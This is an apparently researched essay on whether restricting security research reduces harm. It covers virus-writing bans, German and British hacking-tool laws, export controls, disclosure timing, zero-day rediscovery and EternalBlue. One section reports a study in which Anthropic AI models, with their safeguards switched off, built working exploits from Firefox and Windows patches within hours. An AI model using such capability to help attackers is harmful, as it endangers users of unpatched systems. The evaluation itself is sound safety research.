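The restrictions seem to have hindered the distribution of viruses more than the writing of them. One virus writer described losing a server that the virus-writing scene had relied on and said that people had become afraid to release code. Some websites closed or removed their collections, but new ones appeared, including one in the Netherlands, where offering viruses was illegal. Gordon also reported that the share of search results offering viruses rose from 6.5 percent in March 2000 to 28 percent in August. This comparison is weak because she checked the first 1,000 results in March but only the first 360 in August, and search engines tend to put the most relevant pages first.

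In Gordon's survey at DEF CON, a hacker conference, a sizeable group said that a ban on writing viruses would make them more likely to write one, mostly because they thought the ban would violate free speech. People may not act on such answers, and Gordon did not follow up to see whether they did.

### The Calgary course

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write viruses and other malware. John Aycock, who designed it, argued that a professional who wants to stop viruses should be able to write one. *School without thought* (2003), published in the antivirus industry magazine Virus Bulletin, called the idea "barking up the very wrong tree".

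Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos told Times Higher Education that 80,000 viruses already existed and that universities should not risk letting more escape. Two associations of antivirus professionals argued that students could learn how infections enter a system without writing a self-replicating program, according to eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*. Sophos and Trend Micro said they would not hire anyone who had taken the course, Datamation reported.

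The university went ahead with the course but tried to limit the danger by not offering it online and by teaching students the relevant law and ethics. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*, by Aycock and his head of department, describes the isolated laboratory they built. By 2005 Calgary was adding a course on spam and spyware, and EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* reported a warmer response. The head of one filtering company said he would rather hire an engineer who already knew how such programs worked. That shows a change in employers' attitudes, but nobody compared Calgary's graduates with other students to see whether they became better defenders.

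### Laws against hacking tools

Outlawing a tool is harder than outlawing an attack, because defenders often use the same tools as attackers. A password cracker, for instance, can help an administrator find weak passwords or a thief exploit them. Under the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, members were to criminalise making and supplying tools designed mainly for computer crime, but not using them in authorised testing. Germany and Britain wrote this into law in different ways.

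Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, added in 2007, applies to programs whose purpose is to steal or intercept data. Researchers worried about who would decide what a program's purpose was, and some took exploit code off their websites or moved it abroad. In 2008 Jürgen Seeger, editor of the computer magazine *iX*, reported himself to prosecutors for distributing security tools on a disc, but they declined to charge him. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge to the law in 2009, reasoning that the law does not cover tools with both good and bad uses, and that a person must also intend to prepare a crime.

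German researchers can still be prosecuted for how they find a flaw. *Research Threats*, a list of legal action against researchers, records the case of a programmer who found a vulnerability while examining software for a customer. In 2024 a court fined him 3,000 euros for unauthorised access and spying on data. His offence was accessing someone else's system, which section 202c does not cover.

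Under Britain's section 3A, in force in England since 2008, people commit an offence if they make or supply a tool intending someone to use it for a computer crime, or supply one believing that such use is likely. The second condition worried people who publish tools for anyone to download, since they can usually guess that some users will be criminals. The best-known convictions, however, involve people who sold to criminals. In 2018 Goncalo Esteves received two years in prison for offences that included running a website where customers could check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware.

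The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 was meant to stop piracy. Section 1201 forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works or distributing tools to do so. Since software is copyrighted, the rule can also apply to researchers who bypass a product's protections to test its security. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer whose employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that unlocked Adobe e-books. Prosecutors later dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted the company. Threats of private lawsuits also led a group of Princeton researchers to withdraw a paper that a conference had already accepted.

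### Protection for researchers

The US Copyright Office has recommended an exemption from section 1201 for good-faith security research since 2015. The exemption lasts three years, and the government last renewed it in 2024. It lets researchers break a digital lock but not distribute the tool they used. Also in 2024, the government refused a separate exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, still describes the allowances as limited.

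The Justice Department told federal prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it. Belgium in 2023 and Portugal in 2025 went further and changed the law itself to protect researchers who stay within set limits and promptly report what they find. Germany's justice ministry published a similar proposal in 2024, but the government fell before parliament could pass it. In December 2025 Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers.

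### Export controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies to put under export controls. In December 2013 its members added systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software" to the control list. They defined this as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The members wanted to restrain companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

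The 2013 text controlled the systems that produce intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. A company could therefore export a piece of malware without a licence, but not the system that produced it. Security researchers pointed out that the controlled technology could include an explanation of how an exploit works, which is what a researcher sends to a foreign vendor when reporting a flaw.

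In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring a licence for exports of the listed items to every country except Canada. It also planned to refuse licences, as a general policy, for products that could use zero-days. Google said it might need tens of thousands of licences, partly because its own security engineers worked in many countries. Many other companies and researchers objected, and the department withdrew the draft. Later that year Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for demonstrating new flaws that the vendors can then fix. The company blamed the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the controls.

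In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The American rules that took effect in 2022 allow most such exports without a licence, with tighter conditions for governments and countries of concern. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2017) had already listed export controls among researchers' legal problems, alongside hacking and copyright law. Export controls on encryption are much older and raised similar objections.

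The controls were used against some of the companies they were meant to restrict. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But other companies continued to sell spyware, and it is unclear whether the controls reduced the number of people under surveillance. The controls hindered defenders largely because the wording did not distinguish selling spyware from reporting a bug, a flaw the members could fix without giving up the controls.

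### How many researchers gave up?

*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) has the best numbers on deterrence. To test how companies treat researchers who ask permission, two academics and two independent researchers first wrote to 75 makers of consumer software and electronics about one product each. About half of the letters mentioned the DMCA.

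Only 15 companies gave permission, and most of those attached conditions. Four wanted control over what the researchers published. The research team then compared results for 53 companies, leaving out those that may never have received the request and those with which the team itself ended the exchange, usually because the company wanted a telephone call. Academics received permission from 13 of 33 companies, and independent researchers from two of 20. Mentioning the DMCA made no statistically significant difference.

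Gamero-Garrido and colleagues then sent a survey to 1,369 people who had posted on mailing lists about vulnerabilities, and 110 vulnerability researchers gave usable answers.

| What respondents reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Had feared legal action over their research | 49% |
| Had decided against studying a target because of legal concerns | over 38% |
| Had received a legal threat | 22% |
| Had been a defendant in court | just under 2% |

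Besides legal concerns, the survey asked about four other reasons for avoiding a target, such as lack of time or data, so that respondents would not focus on the law. On average, respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly that legal concerns had stopped them as to agree strongly that one of the other reasons had. One respondent had kept a vulnerability secret for ten years, and another had destroyed their notes. Others released their findings anonymously, and some who received threats published anyway.

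Only 8 percent of the people invited gave usable answers, and those who had been threatened may have been more likely to reply. The survey also can't show how much harm the lost research would have prevented, because someone else may have found and reported the same flaws. Still, the figures disprove a software industry group's claim to the US government that there was little evidence of researchers turning down work because of the DMCA.

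Later interviews suggest how deterring researchers can directly help attackers. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) summarise conversations with dozens of American and British researchers. Some had kept vulnerabilities they found secret for fear of legal trouble. These private collections attract thieves. A stranger offered one researcher a large sum for such a collection and a promise of silence. The researcher refused but admitted considering it.

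Interviewees mentioned contract law more often than any other legal risk, because terms of service often forbid the tests that researchers need to run. Repealing the laws on hacking tools would therefore remove only part of the problem. Some researchers reduce their legal risk by limiting what they test. In *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of how Chilean operators of critical infrastructure receive reports of flaws, the researchers looked only at what an ordinary visitor to a website could see. This kept them within Chile's computer-crime law, but passive observation misses many kinds of flaw.

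### What criminals take from defenders

The case for restricting hacking tools rests on good evidence that criminals use them. In 2020 Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer searched malware samples and incident reports for traces of 129 attack tools that researchers had published. He found that ordinary criminals and state-backed groups had adopted many of them, especially code for hiding inside other programs and for controlling a machine remotely. Tools that were hard to use were much less popular.

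That last finding suggests that publishers could reduce misuse by making their tools harder to use, though this would also inconvenience defenders. Litvak's survey measured reuse, and some of the groups he traced could have written their own tools.

Authorities and companies have acted against misuse of Cobalt Strike without banning the tool. Companies buy it to simulate attacks on their own networks, but criminals have long used pirated copies, including in ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's data until the victim makes a payment. In 2023 Microsoft, a health-sector security group and Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, obtained a US court order allowing them to disrupt servers running pirated copies. In June 2024 police in several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, reported 690 internet addresses to the companies hosting them, which took down 593 within a week.

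In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80 percent over two years. Paying customers kept the product throughout, so the campaign held back attackers far more than defenders. But Fortra was reporting on its own success, and criminals had an incentive to hide their servers better. Microsoft had also reported in 2022, before the court order, that attackers were adopting Sliver, a free tool with similar functions. Fortra's figure therefore shows that one tool became harder to misuse, but it does not measure whether ransomware attacks fell as a result.

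### Would a ban in the 1980s have worked?

Nobody imposed a general ban on virus research in the 1980s, so we can only infer what one would have done. A ban on experiments like Cohen's would probably have done little to delay the first harmful viruses. Amateurs had already invented self-copying programs without his help, a beginner could write one in a few days, and an American ban would not have applied to the Bulgarians who were writing viruses in 1990. Defenders would have lost some of what Cohen learned about how viruses spread, and antivirus software would perhaps have developed more slowly.

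A ban on sharing virus source code might have achieved more. If the four published viruses had stayed private, up to a fifth of the viruses known around 1991 might not have existed. That is an upper limit because some imitators would have copied other viruses or recovered the code from infected files. Many of the variants also did little harm. Enforcing the ban would have required every country with a bulletin board to cooperate, and antivirus researchers would have needed an exemption to exchange samples.

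The effect of restrictions would probably have faded with time. Many early virus writers did it for fun or reputation, and fear of arrest or a lack of examples might have discouraged some of them. But later criminals could make money from malware and pay skilled programmers to write it. In the case of the Morris worm, Berkeley could have closed one of the worm's main routes by fixing the flaw that people had reported to it, which would have been much easier than restricting research.

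## Does publishing software flaws lead to more attacks?

Advocates of full disclosure want to prevent delays like the one that left a known flaw in Berkeley's software until the Morris worm exploited it. They argue that vendors hurry only when the details are public, and that users who know about a flaw can protect themselves before a patch exists, for example by switching off the affected feature. Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that most users can do little without a patch, while attackers can start work at once. Some people doubt that researchers should publish most flaws. In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that finding flaws had not made software much better, so the benefits of disclosure did not outweigh its drawbacks.

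Nobody has run a randomised trial of disclosure, though one could settle much of this question. Researchers would randomly assign newly found flaws to full, coordinated or no disclosure and compare the losses that followed. Without such a trial, they compare flaws that people happened to disclose in different ways. They mostly count attempted attacks because reliable figures on losses are scarce. Secret flaws are the hardest to study because detection software usually recognises an attack by patterns that somebody wrote after learning of the flaw.

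People use "disclosure" for three things. An announcement that a flaw exists helps attackers find it and lets users take precautions. A patch reveals more, since attackers can compare the patched program with the old version. Attack code saves them that work, although defenders can use it to test their systems. Researchers often call such code a proof of concept, a term that covers anything from a program that triggers a crash to a complete exploit.

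### Attacks on secret, published and patched flaws

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used recordings of the traffic at 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. The recordings covered nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the recordings for attempts to exploit each one. Because the traffic had been recorded, they could recognise attacks on flaws that were still secret when the attacks happened.

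Secret flaws had the highest simple average, at 0.55 attacks per computer per day, compared with 0.45 for published flaws without a patch and 0.07 for patched flaws. But most of the attacks on secret flaws came in a single five-day period, and without it their average falls to about 0.16. The researchers put more trust in a comparison that followed each flaw over time. In that comparison, publishing a secret flaw added 0.11 attacks a day, and releasing a patch added another 0.17.

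Attackers may have learned from the patches. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, and 40 days after one was published without a patch. After accounting for the passage of time, Arora and colleagues found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks, while patching a secret flaw set off a spike in attacks that later faded.

The evidence is thin, because attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and attempts on these decoys don't measure damage. One of the simpler comparisons, which estimates that publishing a flaw leads to 0.74 extra attacks a day, seems to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, but the calculation treats this fall as a rise. Correcting the error reduces the estimate to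 about 0.25 extra attacks a day, which is too small to distinguish from chance in this sample.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used far more data: 2.4 billion alerts from systems that watch for suspicious network traffic at 960 firms. It compared flaws that finders published immediately with flaws they first reported privately. After immediate publication, attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms. But the attacks also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same.

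In a post for the LSE's business blog, Ransbotham and Mitra explained that attackers give up on a flaw when their attacks stop working. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws ended earlier, which they took as a sign that full disclosure had also led defenders to act sooner, and they declined to conclude that coordinated disclosure was better. But the same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, because an attack in the first few days is more likely to hit an unpatched machine. The alerts do not show which attacks succeeded. The two groups of flaws may also have differed from the start, for instance if researchers tended to go public when a vendor had ignored them.

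Full disclosure had a larger effect when researchers were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may deliberately take advantage of busy periods, when security staff have to divide their attention. If so, how people disclose flaws matters more now that AI models can find them in large numbers.

Neither study provides much evidence about zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws before they are disclosed. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras of the antivirus company Symantec looked for such attacks in records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) explains that they started with malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched the records for when each file first appeared. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day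 attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and eWeek gives a range of 19 days to 30 months.

The volume of attacks increased by up to 100,000 times after disclosure, according to The Register (2012). That is the largest increase rather than a typical one, and it started from a low base. For example, if an exploit spreads from three computers to 30,000, the volume rises 10,000 times, but the first three may have belonged to government ministries. Bilge and Dumitras also had no comparison group of zero-days that stayed secret, and could not detect exploits that nobody identified. Their results still suggest that secrecy left some victims exposed for most of a year, and that disclosure then brought in many more attackers.

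### Does published attack code help defenders?

Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to patch first, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, studied whether exploit code prompts defenders to act. They began with 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, exploit code came out before the patch for about a third of the flaws, which gave attackers an average head start of 47 days.

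A larger analysis, Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021), draws on patching records from nearly 500 organisations and covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation started 98 days earlier on average. The early code brought defenders no visible benefit, since organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 days for others, and security companies were slower to produce signatures for detecting attacks.

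The ten-day gap may reflect differences in the software rather than an effect of the code. Organisations fixed half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP's business software. If researchers publish early exploits more often for software that organisations patch slowly anyway, that alone could produce the gap.

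Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with published code saw nearly 15 times as much exploitation as those without, at six times as many organisations. Here too, the published code may not be the cause. People have good reason to write exploits for serious flaws in popular software, which criminals would favour anyway, and they sometimes write them because attacks have already begun. Published code can also help antivirus companies recognise attacks, and so count more of them. The researchers raised that possibility after the first study. The later finding that signatures arrived more slowly when code was published early makes it less likely, but does not rule it out.

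Public exploit code existed for 6.5 percent of the flaws, attackers were known to have exploited 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20 percent of the flaws with public code and 2.6 percent of those without. But about two-thirds of the flaws they exploited had no known public code, so withholding such code would not have prevented attacks on those flaws.

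Kenna had a commercial interest in these results, since companies can use published exploit code to help decide what to patch first. The study compared flaws that differ in many other ways, so it can't remove all doubt, although Kenna's chief technology officer, Ed Bellis, said in Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* that the research "should remove any doubt". Repeating the study today would be harder. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, linked much of the growth in published exploit code in 2025 to AI-generated material, some of which does not work.

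### Deadlines for vendors

Publication has a further benefit if it makes vendors write patches sooner. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang tested this in a study presented in 2005 and published in 2010, using records from CERT, the response centre set up after the Morris worm, and from SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of flaws. They found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches earlier, and that vendors were faster to patch flaws that CERT had disclosed. This agrees with the model of Arora, Telang and Xu, in which a vendor spends enough on a quick patch only if it fears publication.

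But publicity does not guarantee a quick fix. In *Towards More Effective Responsible Disclosure for Vulnerability Research*, Bai and Wu found that people had publicly reported all 100 of the recent Linux flaws they checked before developers fixed them, even though Linux has a private channel for such reports. In a larger sample of 1,818 memory errors, developers fixed 22 percent within a day of the public report but left about 8 percent open for more than a month. Some of the people reporting bugs may not have realised that attackers could use them. These early reports also complicate studies of disclosure, because attackers could have learned about a flaw well before its official publication date.

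The usual 90-day deadline relies on the threat of publication. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors that long to release a patch. Under its *90+30 policy*, the team then gives users another 30 days to install the patch before publishing the details. If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the details stay secret until day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes the details, although it may allow up to 14 more days for a patch that is nearly ready. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor has only seven days to release a patch.

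Google (2015) defended its disclosure deadlines partly by arguing that attackers invest much more than defenders in looking for flaws. When its researchers find a flaw in a prominent product, skilled attackers often know about it already. Longer secrecy would then keep the flaw only from less skilled attackers.

In July 2025 Project Zero began to announce each flaw within about a week of reporting it. Willis (2025) explained that the team would name the product, its vendor and the deadline, but not describe the flaw. He was concerned about software that passes through several companies, where the first company's patch protects no one until the others have added it to their products and users have installed the update. According to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, he also said the policy would not help attackers, because the team would withhold attack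 code and technical details until the deadline.

### How fast do attackers act now?

Recent figures suggest that exploitation is getting faster, but companies measure it from different starting points. Google's analysts count from when the patch is released. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative average means that attackers often struck before a patch existed. More zero-day attacks can lower the average even if attackers exploit published flaws no faster.

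VulnCheck measures time to exploitation from the day a flaw appears in CVE, the standard public catalogue. *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that the median time to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6 percent in 2024 to 29 percent in 2025 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026), then fell to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, and that number has stayed steady while the number of published flaws has grown.

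Other companies report much shorter times. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws that the company's network of servers tracked from late 2024 to mid-2026. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36 percent of them and within a week for 63 percent. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 put the share within a week at 71 percent for the third quarter of 2026. VulnCheck's median is longer at least partly because it includes old flaws when someone first notices attacks on them. More than half of the flaws VulnCheck added in 2025 dated from earlier years.

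*Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers exploited 91 percent of flaws with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours, and in one case within 35 minutes. In Cyentia's older data, attackers only ever exploited a fifth of the flaws with public code. CrowdStrike's figure is therefore probably a share of the flaws that attackers eventually exploited, rather than of all flaws with public code.

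All these companies sell security products or services, and fast attacks help to sell them. Still, defenders are much slower than the attackers these companies observe. The rating agency Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*).

### When AI can work backwards from a patch

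Turning a patch into an exploit used to take scarce experts and a lot of time. WannaCry, a worm that spread ransomware around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. The security firm Mandiant studied 25 such cases in 2020 and found that 16 had taken attackers a month or more.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much Anthropic's AI models could shorten the time between a patch and a working exploit. They gave the models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. To show that it had found the right flaw, a model first had to crash the old version but not the patched one. It then had to write an exploit that could read a file normally out of reach. In a second test, with 21 patches for the core of Windows, the exploit had to give an ordinary user full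 control of the machine. Microsoft does not publish Windows source code, so the models had to work from the compiled program.

| Software | Model | Flaws it could trigger | Flaws it could exploit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox (18 patches) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Firefox (18 patches) | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 |
| Windows (21 patches) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Windows (21 patches) | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

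Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Its eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic patching service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of their devices. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview could still trigger 13 of them, and it built a full exploit for one rated unlikely.

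The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own rather than the whole browser, and a real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The researchers had switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. Anthropic may benefit from impressive results, but automatic checks decided whether an exploit had worked.

These results weaken the distinction between publishing a patch and publishing attack code. In the honeypot study, attackers struck an average of 16 days after a flaw and its patch came out together. If they can now build an exploit within hours, withholding attack code gains defenders much less time. Project Zero's 30 days of silence after a patch would mainly protect users from attackers without a capable AI model. The difference Mitra and Ransbotham found between full and coordinated disclosure may shrink too, because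 coordinated disclosure also ends with a public patch.

Open-source projects have an additional problem, because they often publish a fix in their source code before most users can install it. For the Firefox patches, the median gap was 19 days. Mythos Preview could have produced its first exploit 18 days before Mozilla released the corrected version of Firefox. Mozilla has moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases, which shortens the gap without keeping anything secret.

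Even announcing a flaw without giving details may now help attackers find it. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes how researchers mentioned a flaw in the Java library Fastjson before releasing the details. Other people started looking for it, and working exploits followed. This is a single case from a practitioner's blog, and naming a small library narrows the search more than naming a product as large as Windows. But it casts doubt on Willis's assurance that early announcements will not help attackers.

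So far, actual attacks seem to have changed less than the laboratory results suggest. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's investigations, writes that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports that Rapid7 found AI in only 8 percent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. That may be an underestimate, because it isn't always clear from an exploit whether a person or an AI model wrote it. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is already measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

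AI also helps defenders find flaws first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* quotes VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who thinks that for now the most advanced models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before the vendor does. The share exploited may rise above 1 percent, because many of these flaws are recent and attackers have had little time to use them.

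Some open-source developers now question keeping flaws secret even while they prepare a patch. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a mailing-list discussion, Jeremy Stanley wrote in April of being tempted to stop handling AI-assisted reports in secret, because of their growing number and the risk of leaks. Stanley would assume that others could easily find the same flaws. Whether that assumption is right depends on how often people find the same flaw independently.

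## How long do secret flaws stay secret?

Keeping a flaw secret prevents others from attacking with it only until one of them finds it, steals it or reconstructs it from an attack. The first finder may never learn that this has happened. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014. Inventions can lose their secrecy the same way. British government mathematicians devised public-key cryptography in secret, and American academics reinvented it a few years later.

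Rediscovery matters to governments because they keep some flaws for spying instead of reporting them to the vendor. Reporting a flaw gives up a source of intelligence, and it protects few people if rivals and criminals rarely find the same flaws. If they often do, a government that stays silent leaves its own citizens open to attack.

### Two estimates of rediscovery

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) checked whether the flaws behind 207 exploits had become public. The records came from a company they call Busby, which builds exploits for customers that include governments. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, the average life expectancy was 6.9 years from the day Busby found the flaw. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

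They also treated the collection as a stockpile whose owner checks it once a year and discards any flaws that have become public. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.76 percent of the stockpile.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. Two different parties had reported the same flaw to the developers in 340 cases, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome and 21.9 percent for Android.

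The first version of Herr and Schneier's study put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent a year. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) explained that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also withdrew their estimate that flaws kept secret by the US government and rediscovered by others might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year.

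The two studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. Busby wanted flaws that would make good exploits. People who report bugs to Google often use fuzzers, programs that feed junk data to software until it crashes, and two people running similar fuzzers may well find the same flaw. Flaws that are easier to find also seem to be rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its duplicate rate was 16.9 percent for the most severe flaws and 28.1 percent for the next tier.

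The studies also count different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a flaw as found only when somebody made it public, whereas Herr and colleagues counted any second report to the developer. Neither study could count rivals who found a flaw and kept quiet, and those are the discoveries a government most needs to know about. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare two secret stockpiles but could get only one, so they used public discoveries as a stand-in for the second.

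Nobody outside the project can check Busby's data, and the company held back some exploits as too sensitive. It also has a commercial interest in showing that exploits last. Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days, said in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that their average life was closer to one year, and three at most.

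### What the estimates imply over five years

Ablon and Bogart's two main figures suggest quite different risks. If outsiders find flaws at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years means a rate of 0.145 a year (1/6.9). That gives a 13.5 percent chance (1 − e^(−0.145)) that someone discloses a given flaw within a year, more than double the 5.76 percent from the stockpile exercise.

The lower figure is a median of results that varied widely from year to year, so it gives no extra weight to the bad years. The stockpile also included exploits whose fate was uncertain and flaws that had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code. The lifespan calculation left these out. The lifespan figure is the better guide for an agency that wants to know how long a working exploit will stay secret.

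The table shows what each estimate would mean if its yearly rate stayed the same for five years.

| Estimate | Rate per year | Found by others within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Busby's exploits, median year | 5.76% | 26% |
| Busby's exploits, from average life | 13.5% | 52% |
| Duplicate reports, revised | 12.7% | 49% |
| Duplicate reports, first version | 15 to 20% | 56 to 67% |

The second row fits the data well, since half of Busby's exploits had become public after 5.07 years. The last two rows are much less certain. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the developer released a patch, because after that nobody has a reason to report the flaw again. More than 60 percent of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. Perhaps people find the easy flaws quickly and the rest stay hidden, in which case compounding the rate exaggerates the risk. Or perhaps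 more people would have found the flaws if they had stayed unpatched.

Even at the lowest rate, an agency that holds many secret flaws is likely to see at least one become public within a year. With 20 flaws, each with an independent 5.76 percent chance, the probability is 69 percent.

### EternalBlue

Theft can expose a whole stockpile of secret flaws at once. The US National Security Agency (NSA) spent more than five years using EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. According to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald, one former employee called the intelligence it brought in "unreal". Some officials discussed telling Microsoft because of the havoc the tool could cause if it escaped. In the early days, a senior supervisor had to approve its use against each target,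 partly because it tended to crash the computers it attacked.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The NSA warned Microsoft once it learned that the EternalBlue exploit was among the stolen tools, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. On May 12 criminals released WannaCry, a ransomware worm that used EternalBlue to spread between computers. It infected more than 300,000 computers (SC Magazine) in at least 150 countries (Fortune, 2017) and disrupted hospitals in Britain. The US government later blamed North Korea.

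NotPetya followed in late June. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data, and the American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military. The attackers got in through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then used EternalBlue and other methods to spread inside company networks.

The flaws may not have been secret even before the leak. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese group had attacked targets in March 2016 with a version of another NSA tool, delivered through a flaw that Microsoft fixed in the same March 2017 update. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed the tool from traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If so, the target of a secret exploit can learn from the attack how to build one.

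### Secrecy or missing patches?

The risk-modelling company Cyence estimated the losses from WannaCry at up to $4 billion, and the White House estimated those from NotPetya at more than $10 billion, but both figures are rough. Nobody can divide these sums neatly between the NSA's secrecy and the victims' failure to patch, because WannaCry needed both. One can instead ask how much damage would have remained if either had been absent.

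If everyone had installed the March patch, WannaCry would hardly have spread. But its victims had only 59 days to install it, and Moody's recent median time for patching flaws under attack is 87 days. Owners of Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, could not get a free patch until the attack had begun. Administrators also didn't know why this patch mattered more than others. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* points out that the NSA warned Microsoft but not the public, and Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, told the Post that no senior official had stressed how serious the flaw was. Administrators likewise didn't know why Kaminsky's DNS patch mattered more than others.

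If the NSA had reported the flaw when it first found it, the patch would have been about five years old by May 2017, and most computers would have had it. That would probably have prevented most of WannaCry's damage. But criminals might have used the earlier patch to find the flaw and released a worm then. In 2008 the Conficker worm infected millions of computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month before.

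Both causes contributed less to NotPetya's losses. Besides using EternalBlue, NotPetya collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others, including patched ones, so some of the $10 billion in losses would have occurred without EternalBlue.

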